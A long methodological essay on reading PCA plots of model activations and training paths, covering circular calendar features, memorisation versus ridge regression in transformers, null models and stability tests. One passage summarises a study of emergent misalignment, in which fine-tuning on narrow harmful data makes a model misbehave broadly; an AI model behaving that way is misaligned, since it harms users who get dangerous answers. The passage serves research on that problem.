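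Weekday activations from natural text form seven clusters once the shift shared by all seven days is subtracted. In 32,799 excerpts from web pages, the raw activations for one weekday had a typical spread of 0.65 radii, not much less than the 0.90 between neighbouring days, so the points seemed to fill the circle. Gupta and colleagues then replaced the weekday in each excerpt with each of the other six and subtracted the average of the seven versions, which reduced the spread to 0.23 radii. Most of the scatter had come from context moving all seven days together, which looks the same as positions between days in a plot of the raw activations.

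Weekdays may be a special case, as Gupta and colleagues acknowledge, because no day falls between Monday and Tuesday. When Karkada and colleagues treated each date, such as "January 1", as one word, the embeddings of the 365 dates traced the whole loop. So positions between the centres of two months can have a meaning, at least in word embeddings.

Some networks use circular representations to compute. *From Neurons to Neutrons* describes networks trained on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. The vectors for the numbers lie on a circle in the first two principal components. The network averages the vectors of the two numbers being added, and the slice of the circle that contains the average gives the answer.

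Llama 3.1 8B also has a circle of months, but it apparently doesn't use it to answer "what month is six months after August?" Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. Information about the answer was present at the final token by layer 18, but they couldn't reliably find a circle for the answer there until layers 22 to 25. When they copied the relevant part of the activation from a month question into an ordinary sum, the model output the predicted total, or that total plus 100, over 60% of the time, and it never output a month. Totals of 9 and 21 gave different outputs, although both correspond to September and would be the same point on a circle of twelve months.

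Llama uses circular features for the addition, but these features represent ordinary decimal numbers, with periods that include 2, 5 and 10. A researcher could therefore see a real circle in a plot of the months and still infer the wrong algorithm.

Months can also form a circle in a task that needs no calendar arithmetic. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026), a two-layer transformer learned only to identify which words had already appeared in a text. Its representations of the months still formed an ordered circle, which the paper attributes to compressing many words into fewer dimensions.

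### Whether the nuclear patterns are phantom oscillations

In *From Neurons to Neutrons*, networks that predict properties of atomic nuclei arrange proton and neutron numbers in a helix. The paper gives two arguments that the helix isn't a phantom oscillation of the kind Shinn described.

The first is that the network could predict binding energy, the energy that holds a nucleus together, almost as well with relatively few components. The researchers tested this by keeping the leading components at various layers, setting the rest to zero and letting the network finish its calculation. The result shows that the components contain information the network uses, but it doesn't rule out that smoothness caused the waves. Waves caused by smoothness would still contain information about each number's position on the scale. Karkada and colleagues, for instance, could recover the year from the leading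 waves of their embeddings with a simple linear formula. Binding energy depends strongly on the numbers of protons and neutrons, so even these waves could preserve much of the accuracy.

The second argument, that the structure is too rich for phantom oscillations, is more convincing, mainly because even and odd proton numbers separate. The helix could provide a similar test if it has several turns, because it would then need two components with the same fast frequency. On an open scale with smooth similarity, each component has about half a wave more than the one before it, so no two of the first three components can share a fast frequency. A helix with a single turn could be an ordinary Lissajous curve in three dimensions.

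The paper also reports that the helix appears when the network learns to predict binding energy, and that networks trained on values from a textbook formula develop a similar one. Stretching a fitted helix along its axis shifted the predictions by a constant amount, and increasing its radius sharpened their downward arcs. The researchers fitted the helix to the part of the projection that looked most like one, so its exact shape is somewhat uncertain. The changes in the predictions are still better evidence than the plot that the network uses the helix.

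## One basis for 24 transformers during training

Training also produces an ordered series of points, so plots of it can contain the same arcs and turning points. Carroll and colleagues (2025) fitted one basis to 24 small transformers at thousands of checkpoints. Some of the models learned a general method and later replaced it with memorised answers. This change appears as a turn in PC2. A random walk would also produce such a turn, so the researchers had to look for evidence that it was real.

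### A regression task with two good solutions

Each prompt is based on a task, a vector $t$ of eight numbers. The prompt contains 16 pairs of an input $x_i$, also eight numbers, and an answer $y_i$, which is $t\cdot x_i$ plus noise. The model predicts each answer from its input and the earlier pairs. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023) introduced the version that Carroll and colleagues used, in which all the training prompts come from a fixed set of $M$ tasks, and $M$ is called the task diversity.

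A model can solve this problem in a general way with ridge regression, which estimates the task from the examples alone:

$$\hat t_{\text{ridge}} = (XX^\top + \sigma^2 I)^{-1}Xy.$$

The columns of $X$ are the earlier inputs, $y$ holds their answers and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. The memorising solution instead averages the $M$ training tasks, giving more weight to those that fit the examples:

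$$\hat t_{\text{mem}} = \frac{\sum_m w_m t_m}{\sum_m w_m}, \qquad w_m = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_i (y_i - t_m\cdot x_i)^2\Big).$$

Suppose each task is one number instead of eight, the training tasks are 1 and 4, and $\sigma^2$ is 0.125, as in the study. After the example $x=1$, $y=1$, ridge regression estimates the task as 0.89, while the memorising solution correctly estimates it as 1.00. After $x=1$, $y=2$, from an unfamiliar task of 2, ridge regression estimates 1.78, while the memorising solution still estimates 1.00. Memorising is therefore better on the training tasks but can be much worse on new ones. The two solutions become more alike as $M$ grows, because the training tasks cover the space of possible tasks more densely.

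### Outputs as shared coordinates

Carroll and colleagues trained models on fixed sets of $M$ tasks, with $M$ ranging from 1 to 32,768, plus one model that received a new task for every prompt. All 24 models started from the same weights and trained for 150,000 steps, with 2,203 checkpoints each. The researchers drew 512 sequences from a single task that belonged to every fixed training set, and recorded each checkpoint's 16 predictions on each sequence. This gave each checkpoint a row of 512 × 16 = 8,192 numbers. They then fitted one PCA to all 52,872 stacked rows, a method called joint trajectory PCA.

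Each column of this table corresponds to a specific prediction on a specific sequence, whichever model made it, so the models need no alignment and could even have different widths. A row can also be computed from a formula. The researchers computed the predictions of ridge regression and of the memorising solution for each $M$, and projected these ideal solutions onto the components without including them in the fit.

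*The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold* (Mao, Griniasty and colleagues, 2023) compares outputs on a much larger scale. It places 151,407 checkpoints of image classifiers with very different architectures in one space of predictions, using a relative of PCA that works from distances between probability distributions. Architecture affected the training paths through this space much more than the optimiser or the initial weights did.

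### The detour through ridge regression

With very few training tasks, the paths on the plot of PC1 and PC2 go directly to the memorising solution. As the number of tasks $M$ increases, they bend further towards ridge regression before ending at the memorising solution. The paths for the models with 182 and 256 tasks end between the two solutions. With 362 tasks or more, the paths go to ridge regression and stay there.

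The loss on unfamiliar tasks follows a matching pattern. For the seven models trained on 16 to 128 tasks, it falls towards the loss of ridge regression and then rises to the loss of the memorising solution.

| Training tasks | Step with the lowest loss on unfamiliar tasks | Final behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2,570 | Memorising |
| 32 | 3,180 | Memorising |
| 64 | 9,200 | Memorising |
| 128 | 14,700 | Memorising |
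| 256 | 29,700 | In between |
| 1,024 | 145,300 | Ridge regression |

*In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism* (2023) had already reported this forgetting of the general solution across model sizes and learning rates. The rise and fall in performance therefore doesn't depend on PCA. The projection also shows that the models change course on a familiar task, where ordinary loss curves give little sign of it.

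The plotted plane holds only 27.5% of the variance, so a path that passes close to ridge regression on the plot could be some distance from it in the other 8,190 dimensions. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) reports a similar case, using one PCA fitted to the training paths of every size of Pythia, a family of language models. The paths overlapped in the leading components and the differences between sizes appeared in later ones, even though the final models differed from each other by more than consecutive checkpoints did.

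Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, avoided the problem by measuring distances between outputs directly. If $h$ is the trained model, $g$ the general solution and $m$ the memorising one, their measure is

$$d_{\text{rel}} = \frac12\left(1+\frac{d(h,g)-d(h,m)}{d(g,m)}\right).$$

The score is 0 when the model matches the general solution and 1 when it matches the memorising one. A model equally far from both scores 0.5 even if it resembles neither, so the paper also reports the absolute distances. In its regression transformers, models trained on intermediate numbers of tasks started closer to the general solution and later moved to the memorising one. This is good evidence that the detour is real in this kind of task. The same calculation on the 24 models would show how closely each approached ridge regression.

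### What the outputs leave open

Carroll and colleagues explain the detour as a trade-off between loss and complexity. In the Bayesian theory they use, the advantage of a solution with lower loss grows in proportion to the amount of data, while the penalty for complexity grows only with its logarithm. A simple solution can therefore be favoured at first and later give way to a more complex one with lower loss. They estimated complexity with the local learning coefficient, which is roughly an effective number of parameters. Among the models that ended up memorising, complexity increased with $M$ and overtook that of ridge regression around where the detours began. However, it stopped increasing above 32 tasks, perhaps because those models only approximated the memorising solution. For the larger values of $M$ with a detour, the estimates also showed no clear rise when the models changed course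 during training.

The paths on the plot don't show whether this explanation is right. Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, found the same sequence in kernel machines, which predict from fixed measures of similarity between inputs and never learn new internal features. With more training data, the kernel machines first learned the average training task, then something close to ridge regression, and finally the memorising solution. Turnbull and Simon also showed that the general solution is approximately a simplified version of the memorising one, so a model can produce the detour just by learning the simpler parts first. A bend in the outputs is therefore weak evidence for two competing circuits inside a transformer.

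They also delayed memorisation in transformers by removing some of the finer statistical structure from the task set while keeping the number of tasks the same. This suggests that $M$ is partly a proxy for how closely the training tasks resemble a normal distribution.

Finding the mechanism requires looking inside the model, as *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* did for transformers that, late in training, lost their ability to learn from the prompt. Their final strategy combined information stored in the weights with information from the prompt. It is not obvious where such a hybrid would fall on a plot with one ideal solution at each end.

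Joint trajectory PCA can use internal measurements if each column means the same thing in every row. *Structural Inference* (2025) applied it to a single small language model, with one column for each attention head and one row for each combination of dataset and checkpoint. Each entry measured how a head responded to changes in the data. Extending this to independently trained models would again require matching their heads.

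### Whether the turning points are real

Carroll and colleagues warn that random walks also produce turning points in PC2, as Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein showed. They treat the turning points in their own results as meaningful only because each one coincides with the lowest loss on unfamiliar tasks. That loss is a useful check because it is measured on different sequences and doesn't involve PCA. The lowest loss also occurs at quite different times, almost six times later with 128 tasks than with 16, and the turning points in PC2 shift with it.

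This doesn't rule out some contribution from the arc. PC1 closely follows the loss on the familiar task, and the researchers interpret it as a measure of how far training has progressed. If models with more tasks develop more slowly, the artificial turn in PC2 would also come later for them. The coincidence in timing is therefore less independent than it looks. But slow development can't explain why the loss on unfamiliar tasks rises again, or why the paths end near the appropriate ideal solutions.

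The share of variance does little to distinguish the real training paths from random walks. If the 24 models followed independent random walks from a common start, two components would hold about 7% of the variance. If the walks shared about 60% of the squared length of every step, two components would hold about 27%, almost the same as in the study. However, all 24 paths would then follow nearly the same arc and turn halfway along, whereas the real paths fan out according to the number of tasks.

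The third to fifth predictions in each sequence contribute most to PC2. The ideal solutions differ strongly there because the model has seen few examples. This supports the interpretation of PC2 as the difference between ridge regression and memorising, and would be harder to explain if PC2 were only a smooth wave over training.

The plot of PC2 against PC4 is less convincing. It shows a particularly sharp change of direction for the model with 128 tasks, which the researchers emphasise. But in a random walk, PC2 and PC4 both reverse at the halfway point, so the path retraces itself exactly. The artefact would therefore produce a sharp reversal in this plane, so only the differences between models count as evidence.

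### How many sequences, and from which task

The paths barely change once the fit uses at least 16 sequences, or 256 predictions per checkpoint, so the 512 sequences in the main analysis are more than enough to make sampling noise small. Mao and colleagues similarly found that, for image classifiers, a basis computed from 50 of the 50,000 training images preserved the distances between models well.

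However, all the sequences in the regression study come from the same task, and the smaller sets are subsets of the larger ones. The check therefore shows only that the result doesn't depend on how many sequences the researchers drew from this task, and another task might give different paths. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) studied models that learned to continue sequences from randomly generated Markov chains, which choose each symbol according to the preceding one. With more than about 256 chains, the models memorised only some of them. If regression transformers behave similarly, a model that had memorised only some of its tasks, including the one in the plot, could look as if it had memorised them all. The models with 182 and 256 tasks are the most obvious candidates. Repeating the fit with several other training tasks would test this without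 any new training.

The choice of models also affects the axes. Each model supplies the same number of rows, but ten of the 24 end near ridge regression, so ridge regression's predictions have considerable weight in the fit. Four architectures gave very similar component curves, so the curves are unlikely to be an accident of model size. All 24 models in the main analysis share their initial weights, so they provide less evidence about variation between random seeds. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, trained a related regression model from five seeds and found the same stages of development each time. That is reassuring, but their model received new tasks throughout training, so it had no fixed set to memorise.

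### How checkpoint spacing changes the axes

Saving more checkpoints during one period of training gives that period more weight in the PCA fit, just as adding samples gives a prompt condition more weight. Carroll and colleagues combined checkpoints from every 100 steps with others at logarithmic intervals, which are much denser early in training. When they refitted PCA to each set separately, the logarithmic set gave curves similar to those from the combined set, but the evenly spaced set gave noticeably different ones.

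The formulas for the checkpoint times determine how much the weighting changes. For all seven models with a clear detour, loss on unfamiliar tasks is lowest in the first tenth of training, but the share of checkpoints from this period varies a lot. If this share is $\pi$, the formula for pooling two conditions weights the difference between the average early and late outputs by $\pi(1-\pi)$.

| Checkpoints in the fit | Share from the first tenth of training | Weight on the early–late difference |
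|---|---|---|
| Linear | 10% | 0.09 |
| Combined | 30% | 0.21 |
| Logarithmic | 73% | 0.20 |

The combined and logarithmic sets give this difference almost the same weight, which may partly explain why their plots look alike, though the variation within each period also matters. The researchers smoothed the curves from the linear set much less than the others, because its few early checkpoints vary so much. Some of the visible difference between those curves and the others could therefore come from the smoothing rather than the axes.

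The checkpoint spacing affects the claim that the choice between memorising and ridge regression is one of the two main directions of variation during training, but not the change in loss on unfamiliar tasks. With linear spacing, long periods of slow change late in training have more influence, and other differences may matter more. Neither linear nor logarithmic spacing is neutral. Hoogland and colleagues had the same difficulty without PCA, since their boundaries between stages depended on the checkpoint intervals and on whether they measured slopes over linear or logarithmic time.

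One remedy is to resample the paths by the model's progress. Mao and colleagues measured each checkpoint's progress from uniform guesses to the correct labels, then interpolated checkpoints at equal intervals of progress, so that two networks following the same path at different speeds match. This would be harder to apply to the regression models, because a path that passes through ridge regression on its way to memorising doesn't approach a single goal steadily. Spacing the points by distance travelled would avoid choosing a goal, but it would also count random jitter as distance.

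A researcher could instead use the line from the memorising solution to ridge regression as a fixed axis for each model. If $f$, $r$ and $m$ are the 8,192 predictions of the checkpoint, ridge regression and the memorising solution, the position along it is

$$s = \frac{(f-m)\cdot(r-m)}{\lVert r-m\rVert^2}.$$

This is 0 at the memorising solution and 1 at ridge regression, and doesn't depend on which other checkpoints exist. Also reporting the model's distance from the line would show whether the model was near either solution. The line is less useful for very large $M$, where its two ends almost coincide.

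### A random walk with the same steps

The most useful missing comparison is with a random walk matched to the real training runs. *Progressive Cramming* (2026) built such a walk for the paths it studied while compressing text into a few vectors. It kept the real step lengths, shuffled their order and gave each step a random direction. In the smaller models, much of the paths' apparent simplicity was compatible with this random walk.

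For the 24 transformers, shuffling each path separately would remove the movement that the models share and make the comparison too easy to pass. A stricter version would apply the same random rotation to all 24 models' steps between two consecutive checkpoints, with a new rotation for each interval. This preserves the length and timing of every step and the angles between the models' steps within each interval, but destroys any consistent direction over time. The researcher would then add up the steps, refit the joint PCA and measure how closely the turns in PC2 matched the recorded minima of loss on unfamiliar tasks. If the real paths matched much better than hundreds of these random ones, shared movement and the pace of training would not be enough to explain the match.

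## Null models and stability tests

The random walk proposed for the 24 transformers is a null model: artificial data that keep some properties of the real data but lack the structure in question. Null models test whether a picture could arise without that structure. Stability tests check whether the picture persists with different prompts, weights or preprocessing.

### Rerunning the whole analysis

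The researcher picks a statistic $T$, such as PC1's share of the variance or the gap between two conditions, and computes it on the real data and on $B$ artificial datasets. *ParaGeo* (2026) uses the standard formula for the p-value, the probability of a value at least as large as the real one if the null model were true:

$$\hat p = \frac{1+\#\{b : T_b \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B+1}.$$

With 1,000 artificial datasets, the smallest possible p-value is 1/1,001, so a reported p of 0.001 may just mean that no artificial dataset reached the value measured in the real data.

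Every artificial dataset has to go through the same steps as the real one, including the PCA fit. Suppose the real data were 64 rows of noise with 4,096 numbers each. PC1 would explain about 2% of their variance. Fresh noise projected onto that component would have only about 0.02% (1/4,096) of its variance there. A researcher who kept the basis fixed would therefore find about 80 times as much variance on PC1 in the real data and wrongly conclude that the real data had structure. Refitting PCA to each artificial dataset gives about 2%, which matches the real data.

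Any selection step, such as searching for the best-matching layers of two models, also has to be repeated on each null dataset. *Integrated neural dynamics of sensorimotor decisions and actions* looked for components of neural recordings that followed the evidence for a decision. For each artificial dataset, it reran PCA and recorded the best correlation among the top ten components. Similarly, *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) compared the largest difference across all features with the largest differences under shuffled labels. The choice of statistic also matters, because in that study dividing each difference by its standard deviation would have made the shuffled labels look better than the real ones.

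The main null models differ in what they keep:

| Null model | Keeps | Destroys | If the real data stand out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled coordinates | Each coordinate's values | Correlations between coordinates | Some coordinates vary together |
| Shuffled condition labels | All the activations | The link between activation and condition | The conditions differ |
| Random directions | The activations and the number of directions | The choice of directions by PCA | The fitted directions are not interchangeable with arbitrary ones |
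| Random walk with matched steps | The length of each step | The steps' directions and order | The steps are related to each other |
| Reordered steps | Every step and both ends of the path | The order of the steps | The order matters |
| Surrogates with matched covariances | Similarity between times, units and conditions, each taken separately | Patterns that combine the three | Smoothness and correlation are not enough to explain the result |

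### Shuffled coordinates

Parallel analysis, which Horn proposed in 1965, estimates how many components stand out from noise. In the usual version, the researcher shuffles each column of the table separately, refits PCA and repeats this many times. According to *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Dimension under Heavy-Tailed and Mixed-Signals* (2026), the threshold for keeping a component is typically the 50th or 95th percentile of the eigenvalues from the shuffled tables. Some threshold is necessary because PCA gives decreasing eigenvalues even for data without structure (Björklund, 2019, *Be careful with your principal components*).

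*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) applied the method to AI models' benchmark scores, using 10,000 shuffles. With six benchmarks and only nine models, the second eigenvalue was 1.49. The popular rule of keeping every eigenvalue above 1 would have retained a second factor, but 1.49 was below the shuffled data's 95th percentile of 1.92, so the paper kept only one.

For activations, the result of a shuffle test depends on the model's largely arbitrary coordinates. Suppose a large set of activations has the covariance matrix from the first toy example, with 10/3 on the diagonal and 8/3 off it. PC1 has a variance of 6. Shuffling each coordinate independently removes the correlation and leaves a variance of about 10/3 in every direction, so PC1 has more variance in the real data than in the shuffled data. If the researcher first rotates the activations by 45 degrees, the principal components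 lie along the coordinate axes. PC1 still has a variance of 6, but the coordinates are already uncorrelated, so PC1 of the shuffled data also has a variance of about 6. *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations* (2026) identifies this problem and shows more generally that no null model can both preserve each coordinate's distribution exactly and be unaffected by every rotation.

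Very strong components can also hide weaker ones, a problem known as shadowing. Shuffling keeps the strong components' variance and spreads it over the null components, which raises the threshold that weaker components must pass. A later version of the method removes strong components before testing the next.

A path through layers also passes parallel analysis far too easily. In a random walk of 33 points, PC1 explains 61% of the variance. Shuffling each coordinate across the points reduces this to about 4%. The test correctly detects that neighbouring points are similar, but the running sum of updates guarantees that anyway.

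### Shuffled condition labels

To test whether two prompt conditions differ, a researcher can shuffle the condition labels across the activations. If the PCA uses condition averages, the researcher has to recompute both the averages and the basis after each shuffle. In a PCA on pooled activations with equal group sizes, the labels don't affect the axes, so only the test statistic changes.

When the same questions appear under both prompts, the shuffle should swap labels within each question so that the null model doesn't also mix up differences between questions. *ParaGeo*, which studies how the manner of speaking varies, shuffled its 80 classes separately within each sentence, because using the same shuffle for every sentence would only have renamed the classes. A simple classifier had 9.49% accuracy with the real labels and averaged 1.25% with shuffled ones, and none of the 1,000 shuffles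 matched the real accuracy.

Having few questions limits this test. With five questions and two prompts, there are 32 ways to assign the prompt labels within each question. Swapping all the labels leaves the size of the gap unchanged, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/32, or about 0.06, however large the effect. Using more tokens per question doesn't lower this minimum, because all tokens from one response should keep the same label.

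### Random directions

*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) compares principal components with random directions. Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that appears after fine-tuning on narrow harmful data, such as risky financial advice. The paper examines whether fine-tuning shifts an evaluation prompt's activations more predictably when the prompt resembles the training prompts.

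One study fitted PCA to the training prompts' activations before fine-tuning and measured how much of each evaluation prompt's activation lay within the leading components. It then measured how well components of the training prompts' shifts could reconstruct the evaluation prompt's shift. At the final prompt token in layer 32 of 64, a curve relating the two measurements had an $R^2$ of 83.9% with 128 components, compared with 3.4% when 128 random directions replaced the training-prompt components. The difference was smaller at layer 64 (26.3% against 4.4%) and for averages over all prompt tokens at layer 32 (24.6% against 9.0%).

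This rules out the idea that any 128 directions would work, but the control is weaker than it looks. These models have 5,120 coordinates, so 128 random directions capture about 16% of the length of almost any activation, and a quantity that varies so little between prompts can't predict much. Random directions do contain information when used individually. In another part of the study, the squared projections onto 150 random directions predicted how harmless the fine-tuned model's answers would be, with an $R^2$ of 0.22 to 0.52. Components fitted to unrelated prompts would be a more demanding control, since the share of each activation they capture would also vary between prompts.

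### Random walks with matched steps

*Progressive Cramming* optimised a single input vector until a frozen language model could reproduce a passage from it, then lengthened the passage one token at a time. The successive vectors form a path. The paper counted the principal components needed to explain 99% of the variance in each path, and in random walks with the same step lengths.

| Model | Components, real path | Components, random walk | Paths with bunched steps |
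|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | 13.1 | 14.7 | 10% |
| SmolLM2-360M | 15.3 | 18.3 | 12% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 33.2 | 40.6 | 60% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82.8 | 51.3 | 100% |

A long random walk with equal steps needs only about 61 components to reach 99% of its variance, however many steps it has, because the $k$th component's share is $6/(\pi^2k^2)$. Needing only 83 components in a space of 4,096 dimensions is therefore not strong evidence of simple structure. Walks with uneven steps usually need even fewer components, which probably explains the lower values in the table.

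The paths of the three smaller models need 11% to 18% fewer components than the random walk, so their steps are only slightly more aligned than chance. The 8B model's path needs 61% more components than the random walk, so although it is low-dimensional compared with the whole space, it is not low-dimensional compared with the walk. A one-sided test for fewer components would have missed this difference.

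*Progressive Cramming* interprets the extra components as organised movement into new directions, but treats the component count only as supporting evidence. The count supports this interpretation only weakly, because disordered movement can also raise it. A walk that keeps returning towards a centre, or whose steps partly undo earlier ones, also spreads its variance over more components than a free random walk does.

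The last column of the table comes from a different null model, which keeps the real steps and changes only their order, to test whether long steps tend to follow long ones. The correlation between the lengths of successive steps was about zero in the two smallest models and 0.44 in Llama. This fits the paper's description of a path that stays in one region for a while and then jumps to another.

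The percentage of paths that pass also depends on their length, which averaged 38 points in the smallest model and 1,438 in Llama. When the researchers measured each step by optimisation effort instead of distance, the correlation rose only from 0.16 to 0.29, but the share of paths that passed rose from 38% to 100%. They attribute most of the higher pass rate to the longer paths, which make a weak correlation easier to detect.

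### Curvature that the projection adds

Quemy (2026), in *The Depth Flow of Token Representations Is Nonlinear*, followed 25,268 vocabulary tokens through Pythia-160M. At each layer, Quemy averaged the activations from all positions just before a given token occurred, which gave each token a path of 13 points. Quemy fitted a shared basis of 16 components to 8,000 tokens from all layers, after scaling the layers to the same size. The basis captured 82.7% of the pooled variance, but only 12% of the variance at layer 0 and 52% at the output.

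Quemy then predicted each held-out token's next step from its current position. The null models ignored position and used the same normal distribution for every token at a given transition between layers. Null A had a separate distribution for each transition, null B used one for all transitions, and null C added correlations between components to A. A local estimator, which averaged the steps of the 64 nearest tokens, beat A on all 12 transitions by 8.4 to 29.1 nats (units of log-likelihood), and beat B by more. A token's position therefore helps predict its next step. Null C beat the estimator on three transitions because the estimator's noise had no correlations. When these were included, the estimator beat C on all 12. A null model that is less flexible than the model it is compared with can lose for reasons unrelated to the claim being tested.

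These nulls also couldn't be used to tell whether the layers really bend the paths. In the 16 components, a quadratic map predicted the steps better than an affine one (a linear map plus a constant) at every transition. To test whether the projection was responsible, Quemy built an artificial flow that was affine in all 768 coordinates and applied it to the real activations. In the 16 components, the quadratic map still predicted better at all 12 transitions, and its advantage was 88% as large as it had been for the real steps. When Quemy replaced the real activations with samples from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance, the quadratic map did not predict better at any transition.

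Most of the apparent curvature therefore came from the irregular shape of the cloud of activations. This kind of control is useful well beyond this study. The researcher changes the data so that the claim is false in the full space, keeps the data's other properties as intact as possible, then applies the same projection and examines the result.

Negative results also need controls, to show that the test could have detected an effect. Quemy tested whether Pythia's layers push tokens towards denser regions. Steps pointed towards higher density for 48% of tokens, compared with 49% when each step was paired with another token's density. The same test was positive for every token in simulated data with such a push, so the negative result is evidence against one in Pythia.

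### Surrogates that keep the covariances

Ordinary shuffles can't reproduce data that are both smooth over time and correlated across units. *Value and choice as separable and stable representations in orbitofrontal cortex* explains that shuffling time points keeps the data's dimensionality but destroys their smoothness, and shuffling conditions does the reverse. Both properties limit how much a neural pattern can change, so either could make patterns at different times look alike.

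Elsayed and Cunningham published a method called tensor maximum entropy in 2017. The researcher estimates three covariance matrices from the real data, one each for times, units and conditions. For language model activations, "time" could be the layer or token position, and the units would be the coordinates. The method draws surrogate datasets from the most random distribution that has those three covariances on average. If a result is clearly stronger in the real data than in the surrogates, then smoothness over time, correlation between units and similarity between conditions alone do not explain it.

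The null model can't test whether the explained variance is meaningful. PCA computes its components and their variances from the covariance between units, which the surrogates preserve, so the surrogates will have roughly the same explained variance as the real data. The test statistic has to measure something the surrogates destroy, such as whether one condition moves along a component at a particular time.

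The outcome of a significance test also depends on the number of units. *Rotational dynamics in motor cortex are consistent with a feedback controller* tested for rotating activity by repeating its analysis on 1,000 surrogate datasets. Some significant neural results became non-significant when the researchers reduced the number of neurons to match the number of signals in their muscle and movement data. A non-significant result from few units may only reflect a lack of data.

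*The Largest Response Component in the Motor Cortex Reflects Movement Timing* found components that were almost identical in all conditions, and tested them against a simpler surrogate that keeps each neuron's mix of fast and slow changes. In 1,000 repetitions for each of six datasets, no surrogate component shared more than 18% of its variance across conditions, compared with up to 98% in the real data. Smoothness alone therefore did not explain the similarity. For two prompts that end in the same token, this null model would be too easy to beat, because the real paths start at the same point and the surrogate paths don't.

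### Refitting on other prompts

A simple stability test is to resample the questions with replacement, refit the basis and repeat. The researcher should keep each question's layers, tokens and conditions together, because activations from one question are not independent. *Progressive Cramming* took the equivalent approach for a different measurement, resampling its 50 texts instead of their thousands of tokens.

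Fitting on half the questions and projecting the other half is a stricter test. Suppose two system prompts have no effect, and each gives 50 activations of independent noise with variance 1 in all 4,096 coordinates. The two averages will be about 12.8 units apart by chance. Projected onto the line between those averages, the activations used in the fit form two clusters nearly 13 standard deviations apart. New activations projected onto the same line overlap almost completely, with a typical gap of about 0.2 between their averages. Real activations spread less evenly across directions, so this chance separation is smaller, but a gap in the data used for the fit is still poor evidence that the prompts have an effect.

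*Progressive Cramming* reports such a failure, though with a learned basis instead of PCA. The researchers trained one set of 256 directions on 50 texts together. With these directions, a single vector could store 742 tokens on average, compared with 957 for directions trained on each text separately. On 50 new texts, the same directions let a vector store only 8.7 tokens.

Splitting the data also shows how noisy the averages are. Quemy divided the occurrences of each token into random halves and compared the two averages at the final layer. The noise was 40% of the typical distance between tokens for tokens that occurred five times, and 2% for those that occurred more than a thousand times. Ideally, a plot of condition averages should also include their noise relative to the distances between them.

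With several personas, the researcher can leave one out, refit the basis and project the omitted persona onto it. If a jester persona moves from one end of PC1 to the middle, its activations largely determined the original axis. With only two conditions, leaving one out means fitting the basis on the other alone, which can miss the difference between them entirely. In that case, it is more useful to leave out one layer at a time, especially the last layer, where activations often have the largest norms.

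Stability tests should also vary the number of components, the weights and the preprocessing. In Quemy's study, the quadratic map beat the affine one on all 12 transitions with 8, 16, 32 or 64 components. The local estimator won 12 with 8 components but only one with 64, because its 64 nearest tokens were no longer close enough to be local. In Pythia-410M, the quadratic map won only 9 of 24 transitions with 64 components. Quemy had fewer tokens for that model, and cutting the Pythia-160M data to the same size caused a similar drop. A result that changes with the settings may therefore reflect a limit of the estimator rather than a fault in the claim.

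### Why components with similar variance rotate

Individual components can change a lot between resamples even when the overall picture is stable. Gerald North and colleagues proposed a rule of thumb for this in 1982, for climate data. With $N$ independent samples, the sampling error of an eigenvalue is roughly

$$\delta\lambda \approx \lambda\sqrt{2/N}.$$

If this error is comparable to the gap between neighbouring eigenvalues, their components will mix.

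Suppose normally distributed activations have true variances of 5 and 4 along two axes. With 100 samples, the errors are about 0.71 and 0.57, and the gap is only 1. In about one sample in seven, the second axis will even have the larger variance. The sample will also contain some accidental covariance $c$ between the axes, typically about $\sqrt{5\times4/100}=0.45$. With sample variances $s_1$ and $s_2$, PC1 turns away from the true axis by an angle $\theta$, where

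$$\tan 2\theta = \frac{2c}{s_1-s_2}.$$

For $c=0.45$ and a gap of 1, PC1 rotates by 21 degrees. With 1,000 samples, the typical angle falls to 8 degrees. If the true variances are equal, as for the circle of months, noise alone determines the angle, and more samples don't make the direction of PC1 more stable.

$N$ must be the number of independent samples. A hundred questions with 50 tokens each are closer to 100 samples than to 5,000, and the 33 points on a layer path aren't independent. Björklund adds that components become more robust with more samples but not with more measured traits, so a wider model doesn't make up for having too few samples. Scores on components that aren't distinct also have very large standard errors, which makes those scores a poor basis for interpretation.

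Mixing between PC2 and PC3 is worse than mixing between PC1 and PC2, because it changes which plane the plot shows, while the latter only rotates the plot within the same plane. If the first three components had variances of 10, 5 and 4, the plane estimated from 100 samples would typically tilt about 20 degrees from the true plane.

### Comparing planes by their principal angles

To compare two fits without depending on the order or rotation of the components, the researcher can extend the smallest-angle formula from the vision networks to all $k$ singular values:

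$$\cos\theta_i = \sigma_i(U_A^\top U_B), \qquad i=1,\ldots,k,$$

The $\theta_i$ are the principal angles. If two fits find the same plane but one has its axes turned by 45 degrees, the cosine between their PC1s is only 0.71, yet both principal angles are zero. If the planes share the direction $e_1$, but the second direction is $e_2$ in one fit and $0.6e_2+0.8e_3$ in the other, the angles are 0 and 53 degrees. The largest angle therefore matters most for deciding whether two plots show the same plane.

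Two random planes in 4,096 dimensions almost always have both principal angles above 87 degrees. This is a weak baseline for judging a 60-degree angle between planes fitted to activations, because activations concentrate their variance in far fewer directions, so unrelated prompts could give similar angles. A more realistic test compares the angle between planes fitted to different tasks with the angle between planes fitted to two halves of the data.

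A result can be stable across resamples and still be an artefact. Two unrelated random walks produce almost identical arcs in nearly perpendicular planes, so matching arcs with large principal angles between their planes suggest that the shape comes from adding up successive updates. Small angles don't rule this out, because if the updates are perpendicular to each other and nearly the same for every question, they produce the same arc in the same plane in every resample.

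### A protocol for a two-condition layer plot

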